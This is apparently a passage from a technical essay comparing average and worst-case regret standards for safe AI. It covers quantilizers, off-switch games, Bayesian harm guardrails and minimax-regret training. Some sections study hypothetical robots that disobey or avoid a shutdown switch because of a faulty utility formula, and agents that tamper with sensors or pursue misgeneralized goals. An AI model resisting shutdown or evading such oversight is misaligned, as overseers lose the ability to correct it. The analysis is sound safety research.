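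By Markov's inequality, a guarantee about an agent's average performance limits the share of goals on which it does badly. If a quantity is never negative and has average δ̄, it can be at least c in no more than a fraction δ̄/c of cases, since those cases alone would otherwise push the average above δ̄.

| Average regret | Share of goals with regret of 0.1 or more, at most | Share with regret of 0.5 or more, at most |
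|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.2% |

The same inequality applies to the recovered model. If its average error is 0.05, up to half of the transition probabilities may be wrong by 0.1 or more. We can therefore conclude only that the agent's model is accurate for most transitions, and the others could include the ones that matter most.

A bound on average regret guarantees low regret on every goal only if the bound is so low that a single bad goal would push the average above it. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, each combination has 26 thresholds, which makes 52,000 goals. To ensure a regret below 0.1 on every goal, the average regret must be below 0.1/52,000, or about 0.000002. This is the same calculation as dividing Bayesian regret by the prior weight of an environment,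 with each goal having a weight of 1/52,000.

### What bets cannot reveal

Nayebi also considers agents that see only observations. The agent knows the history so far and bets on whether some pattern of observations will follow a given series of actions. Low average regret again implies that the agent mostly bets correctly when one side is clearly more likely.

But these bets do not show how likely the pattern is. An agent bets on the pattern whether the pattern's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best choice is the same for every such bet, so no observer could tell from these bets which environment an optimal agent was in.

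The observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent choices between betting on the pattern and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the pattern to a lottery with a chance of 0.75 but not to one with a chance of 0.85, the observer estimates that the probability is between the two. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, this bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11. With one lottery, the bound allows a typical error of 0.5 even if regret is zero.

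Part of Wentworth's theorem also holds for average regret. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a success probability of at least 0.75. The agent must then do badly after at least one of them. Nayebi proves that such a conflict occurs in at most 3δ̄ of random draws of pairs of histories and bets, or 6 per cent for an average regret of 0.02. This shows what the agent has to remember, but the agent may also remember irrelevant details. To rule these out, Nayebi has to assume minimal memory, as Wentworth did. If two agents have vanishing regret and remember only what clear-cut bets require, their memories are equivalent up to relabelling.

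Even an observer who knows the exact transition probabilities cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients. These probabilities fit a world where the same patients would recover on either treatment, and also one where the drug cures exactly those whom the placebo would not. Nayebi shows that in general one cannot answer such questions from an agent's performance on these goals. One would need further assumptions about how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

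### Goals are not environments

Nayebi's average covers tasks in one environment, so it is not Bayesian regret. An agent can have very low Bayesian regret and still have an inaccurate model of its actual environment.

Suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to an environment where p is 0.5 and 0.01 to one where p is 0.9. The agent has to choose between "at most 17 successes in 25 attempts" and "more than 17". A Bayes-optimal agent chooses "at most 17", which has a probability of 0.98 if p is 0.5 but 0.002 if p is 0.9. Its regret is zero in the first environment and almost 1 in the second, so its Bayesian regret is about 0.01. An observer who used the extraction procedure would get an estimate near 0.5 in both environments.

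An earlier result of this kind does cover a range of environments. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Keeping regret low under such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two parts, X and Y, where X causes Y. The transition probabilities usually fit the opposite direction equally well, and they are all an agent needs for planning in the unchanged environment. But if someone interferes with X, the agent needs to know whether Y will change too.

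The agents in that theorem know which change has occurred, so their regret does not include any loss from having to find this out. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to infer from their own experience which environment they are in. Of these theorems, theirs is the closest to the worst-case regret of a learning agent.

| Theorem | Performance measured over | Requirement | Does the agent know its environment? |
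|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | States and data, weighted by a prior | Highest average | No, it has a posterior |
| Richens and Everitt | Changes to the environment | Low regret for each | It knows which change has occurred |
| Richens and colleagues | Goals in one environment | Low regret for each | The theorem infers that it must |
| Nayebi | Goals or bets in one environment | Low average regret | The theorem infers that it mostly must |
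| Yamin and colleagues | Goals and hidden environments | Low regret for each | It has to find out |

The theorem by Yamin and colleagues can be restated in Bayesian terms, and a simple maze illustrates what the restatement loses. The exit lies to the left of a junction in one version of the maze and to the right in the other. The junction looks the same in both, but every route to it passes a sign that shows the correct direction. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one, and discounting is negligible.

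The agent's regret in the first version, r₁, and in the second, r₂, are also its probabilities of turning the wrong way. Its memory at the junction must differ enough between the versions to produce different turns. Yamin and colleagues measure this difference by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that the distance is at least 1 − r₁ − r₂. If the regret is at most 0.1 in both versions, the distance is at least 0.8.

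Suppose we know only the agent's Bayesian regret B. If the two versions are equally likely, r₁ + r₂ equals 2B, so a Bayesian regret of 0.1 also guarantees a distance of 0.8, and the restatement loses nothing. But if the first version has probability 0.99, an agent that always turns left has a Bayesian regret of only 0.01 and doesn't need to remember the sign. With these probabilities, r₁ + r₂ can be as high as 100B, so the Bayesian regret guarantees a distance of 0.8 only if it is at most 0.002.

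## What difference does the choice make to proposals for safe AI?

In the maze example, an agent that ignores the sign has a Bayesian regret of only 0.01 but always goes wrong in one version of the maze. An AI system can have the same flaw if its designers judge it by an average and the dangerous cases are rare. Three proposals for safe AI deal with such cases differently. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better actions that people might plausibly take, which limits the harm it can do by accident. In an assistance game, a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. A cautious harm bound blocks an action if its risk of harm is too high under even one plausible theory of the world.

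| Proposal | What it averages over | Where it takes the worst case | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Actions from a trusted distribution | All hidden costs that are low on average under that distribution | The trusted distribution |
| Assistance game | Human preferences, weighted by the machine's prior | Nowhere | The prior and the model of human behaviour |
| Cautious harm bound | Outcomes within each theory | Theories that remain plausible | Some theory with positive prior weight must be true |

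### Sampling from trusted actions

An agent that maximises expected utility may choose an extreme action when its utility function leaves out the action's main effects. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. In 2016, Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative.

A quantilizer needs a distribution p over actions that its designers trust, such as the choices a competent person might make. It ranks these actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1 per cent. An action in that group becomes 1/q times as likely as before and all others get probability zero, apart from a possible tie at the boundary. If P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

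P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the utility function omits, with c(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

The designers don't need to know the cost function c. If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.0001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. For example, if a human trader would crash the market in one decision out of 10,000, the quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 100, while a maximiser might do so every time.

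A quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any method that gives the same protection. If a method gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, it would break the bound whenever that action was the only harmful one. No action's probability can therefore exceed p(a)/q, and an agent maximizes expected utility within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

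The guarantee is useful only if trusted actions rarely do harm. *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out their own frequent mistakes. The post also credits Kosoy with the argument that quantilizers give the best lower bound on true utility (stated utility minus the hidden cost).

Suppose the stated utilities of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their average hidden cost is at most 0.005. A quantilizer then has an expected stated utility of 1 − q/2 and a hidden cost of at most 0.005/q, so it guarantees a true utility of at least

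1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.9. Copying the trusted distribution guarantees only 0.495. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer turns into a maximiser, and the guarantee falls without limit.

Choosing q this way applies maximin over all permitted cost functions. Kosoy has remarked that quantilization is a special case of infra-Bayesianism. In this case, the set-valued hypothesis contains every cost function whose average under the trusted distribution is low enough.

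In this example, q = 0.1 is also the minimax regret choice. An adversary does the most damage by putting the whole cost on a tiny share of the actions that the quantilizer might take. Other actions worth nearly 1 remain, so someone who knew the costs could still get nearly 1, and the quantilizer's worst-case regret is therefore 0.1. With only a few actions, the adversary may have to lower the best achievable utility too, and the two rules can then differ.

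A quantilizer's cost bound holds for each cost function, so it also holds on average under any prior over cost functions. But a Bayesian agent with such a prior has no reason to quantilize. It takes the action with the highest stated utility minus expected cost, and that action may be disastrous if the prior is wrong.

Even the least favourable prior doesn't lead a Bayesian to quantilize. In the example, this prior can put all its weight on a single cost function, which lowers the true utility of every action in the top tenth to exactly 0.9. These actions then tie, so a Bayesian may always take the same one, and an adversary could concentrate the cost on that action. As with acts a and b in the three-act table, only a particular mixture has the guarantee.

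The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many separate choices. Two independent choices with q = ⅛ can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas quantilizing over pairs limits the factor to 8. For example, a trading agent's trusted distribution might be to buy or sell a share each minute according to a coin toss. With q = ½, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely. But if another computer records a million trades as binary digits and runs them as a program, the agent could use its trades to write a harmful program that coin tosses would practically never produce.

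If hidden costs add up over decisions, the factor of 1/q applies to the total, so it is safe to make the choices separately. To rely on this, the designers would have to know that harm never depends on a combination of actions. Ordinary behaviour may also be more harmful than it looks, because small acts can have large effects in the long run. If the expected harms of these acts are large but are cancelled by equally large benefits, a quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

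### Letting people switch the machine off

A quantilizer treats its stated utility as fixed and protects against what that utility leaves out. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's utility, but the robot doesn't know what that utility is and has to learn about it from the human's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small game of this kind to study when a robot would allow a person to switch it off. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human lets it proceed only when U is at least 0, so the three options are worth

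- E[U] for acting immediately,
- 0 for switching itself off, and
- E[max(U, 0)] for waiting,

where E is the expectation under the robot's belief. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative.

Suppose the robot believes U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the human would block the action if U were −4. The robot waits for the same reason anyone accepts free information before a decision.

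This reasoning requires the human's decision to carry information about U. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting can't beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², the robot's incentive to wait is

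σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot's incentive to defer is therefore stronger when it is less certain whether the action is good or bad. A designer could make the robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior.

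*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the human and the robot both know the distribution from which the utility of the robot's action is drawn. A real robot has only its own belief, which may be wrong. Suppose the action is worth 1 to the human if it is harmless and −4 if it is harmful, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Suppose also that the human makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, and that the robot gives harm a probability of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.1. The robot expects 0.95 from acting and about 0.94 from waiting for the human's decision, so it acts without waiting. This lowers the human's expected utility from 0.835 to 0.5.

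If the human is perfectly rational, the result also holds fully under the worst-case standard. Waiting always gives max(U, 0), so it has zero regret for every possible preference, and the robot needs no prior to choose it. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the largest regrets are 4 for acting, 1 for switching off and 0.2 for waiting. A robot that chooses among these three options by worst-case regret therefore waits, even if its prior makes it overconfident.

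The drawback of that robustness is that a robot with excellent evidence that an action is good would still wait, losing 0.05 on average because of the human's mistakes. The robot also needs an upper limit on how often people err. If they could be wrong more than a quarter of the time, waiting would have a worst-case regret above 1, and the robot would do better by this standard to switch itself off.

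### An error in the utility function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a failure that neither standard would prevent. A robot must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a feature of the human's preferences, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54 and prefers it whatever θ is.

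Nothing the human says about θ will change the robot's decision. The faulty formula and a harmful θ occur together in 5 per cent of cases, which reduces the human's expected utility by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in any case, so building the robot leaves the human worse off in expectation. An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. Minimising worst-case regret would not help either, because the true preferences are outside the robot's hypothesis class and the risky action dominates the safe one under the faulty formula.

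Carey then gives the robot a switch that forces it to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This gives a utility of 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is not, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward makes it shut down even when its formula is correct. A reward equal to what it expects from continuing makes it nearly indifferent, so even a trivial benefit is enough to make it avoid the switch. Carey concludes that safety should depend on something easier to check than an entire prior and utility function, such as one small verified module.

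*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to. The agent must know the relevant hidden variable, such as the human's values, from its observations. It must also know what the human has observed and control whether it shuts down. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions replace a prior over preferences with near-complete knowledge of the human, which is a lot to require of a machine that may contain errors.

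*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care about human preferences. An attempt to stop such an agent is a credible signal that people object to its plan, which gives it a reason not to evade the order. According to the paper, an agent that sometimes disobeys is also a long way from one that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. This is reasonable for agents whose values are roughly right. Carey's faulty robot tries to serve the human, but it misreads what the warning implies about the value of its action.

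### The most cautious plausible theory

An agent could also have a separate guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and blocks any that are too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose basing the decision on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. That member could be outvoted, but if the committee acts only when its most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too.

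The guardrail ranks theories from highest to lowest Bayesian posterior probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
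| B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The average predicted risk in this example is about 0.033. With α = 0.01, all three theories remain, and the cautious estimate is 0.6. With α = 0.1, theory C drops out because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total, and the estimate falls to 0.01. A guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would therefore allow the action if it used the average or the larger α, but block it if it used the smaller α.

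Bengio and colleagues choose α using the same fact about inverse posterior weights as Hutter's result for a single agent over time. This fact implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than this product, then with the same probability the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step and the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. For a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and an allowed failure probability (δ) of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0005.

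This guarantee does not require independent observations. Bengio and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and all theories are distinct. After some finite number of observations, it is enough to consult the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The result doesn't specify that number.

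The cautious bound combines both standards. It uses a prior to select which theories to consider, then takes the worst case among them. It is also a frequentist guarantee, since it holds with high probability under each theory that has enough prior weight.

A purely Bayesian guardrail would use the average risk across theories, weighted by posterior probability. Its estimates would be right on average if the true theory were drawn from the prior, but they can be far too low under a particular theory. If the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.05, an average risk of 0.01 is compatible with a true risk as high as 0.2. This limit is the average risk divided by the true theory's posterior probability, just as dividing Bayesian regret by an environment's prior probability bounds the regret in that environment.

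An agent can have a low risk of harm and still have high regret. A guardrail that blocks every action satisfies the harm bound but makes the agent useless. Bounding regret would also require a limit on how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help, as advisors do for agents that face traps.

A test of the idea used a bandit with ten levers that explodes if any single reward is too high, which models a conflict between profit and safety. Each lever has or lacks each of ten features, and an unknown subset of those features determines its average reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible subsets as equally likely, and each run lasts at most 25 steps.

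With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on average risk. For a 5 per cent failure rate, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005 here, because the true theory has a prior of only 1/1,024.

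Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 0.1. If every action had that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93 per cent. Designers therefore need to limit the total risk over a run, as they do for quantilizers that make repeated choices.

The cautious set can also help prevent tampering with sensors. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data will not distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

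All this assumes that some theory in the class is true. Bengio and colleagues list this assumption among the open problems, along with the computation required and errors in learned estimates. They would like bounds for theories that explain only part of the data, and infra-Bayesian hypotheses are meant to serve the same purpose.

### Training on the worst cases

The choice of standard also affects how an agent learns its goal. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether training for low worst-case regret prevents this better than training for high average reward.

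Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in 1,000 mazes. In 999 of them the cheese is in the top left corner, and in one it is elsewhere. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails only in the other maze. If failure costs 1, its average regret is 0.001 and its worst-case regret is 1. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may produce this mouse, but training that gets worst-case regret below 0.01 cannot.

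Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument in general. Let α now be the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict, and β the share after deployment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C in each of these levels. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the highest possible. If α is at most ε, then some accepted policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses more than βC on average after deployment. One such policy is best for the wrong goal in every level and bad for the right goal wherever the two conflict. It loses at most 1 in each conflicting level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed ε.

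A policy within ε of the minimax regret comes within ε of the best average reward after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level and the minimax regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best average reward for every mix is within ε of the minimax regret.

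The two objectives differ because training is imperfect, since a policy with exactly zero average regret would also have zero regret in every level of positive probability. The first theorem shows that an acceptable policy can misgeneralize, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

Minimax regret gives a weaker guarantee if the agent can't see the level. Suppose the class also contains the two-button environments, where no agent can get its worst-case regret below ½. A mouse that ignores the cheese half the time can still be minimax, because its regret in the mazes is no higher than the regret it can't avoid in the two-button environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that keeps reducing regret in other levels once the worst-case regret can't be reduced further.

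### When regret-based training worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three types of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and an agent may learn to go to the dish instead. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

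Ordinary training, called domain randomisation, drew levels from a fixed distribution. The other two methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, used an adversary that searched for levels with high regret. Both store the highest-regret levels found so far and train on them again, and ACCEL also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the two goals.

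Both adversaries need an estimate of regret. One estimator compared the agent's current reward with the highest reward it had achieved in that level. The other calculated the best possible reward exactly, which can't be done for most real tasks.

Separating levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training levels. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent to avoid misgeneralization in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. With lower shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the wrong goal on separating levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked with a share of 1 per cent, and some worked with less. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested.

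Longer ordinary training was not an adequate substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, it eventually stopped the agent from misgeneralizing when 1 in 1,000 levels distinguished the goals. When fewer levels did, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The results also depended on how easily the agent could notice the wrong goal. In the main experiments with the dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When each position appeared once, all methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

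Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, using an adversary that looked for levels with low reward. In most runs in the corner maze, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy gets zero reward in such levels, so the agent learned almost nothing and did badly even in ordinary ones. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing one if its regret estimates are accurate.

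### When it failed

Regret-based training still failed when the adversary could not find levels that separated the goals. If the original training distribution contained no such levels, neither replay nor the restricted edits could produce one. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without separating levels in the original distribution. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust method when separating levels were rare. Some agents also had blind spots, positions in the maze where they failed to find the cheese.

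Inaccurate regret estimates caused a worse failure in the key maze. An agent that wastes time on keys rarely gets a high reward in a level with few chests, so its best past reward is far below what is possible. The estimated regret is therefore low in the levels where the agent most needs practice. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The method also needs correct rewards in rare levels. The researchers assume that the training designer can reward the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is, but real designers may not have specified what they want in unusual situations. Quantilizers and assistance games address that problem, while minimax-regret training addresses an agent's failure to learn a goal that its rewards already express.

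*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) focuses on estimating regret better in order to find useful training levels. It repeats a known guarantee that, under certain conditions on rewards, an agent at equilibrium with a regret-maximising adversary can solve every solvable level. The guarantee does not cover training that stops before reaching equilibrium.

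*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires knowing the optimal policy. It instead selects levels by "learnability", which favours levels that an agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This can make training more efficient, but it could overlook goal misgeneralization. If a mouse always goes to the corner, a maze with the cheese elsewhere would have a low learnability score because the mouse never solves it, even though the mouse's regret there is 1.
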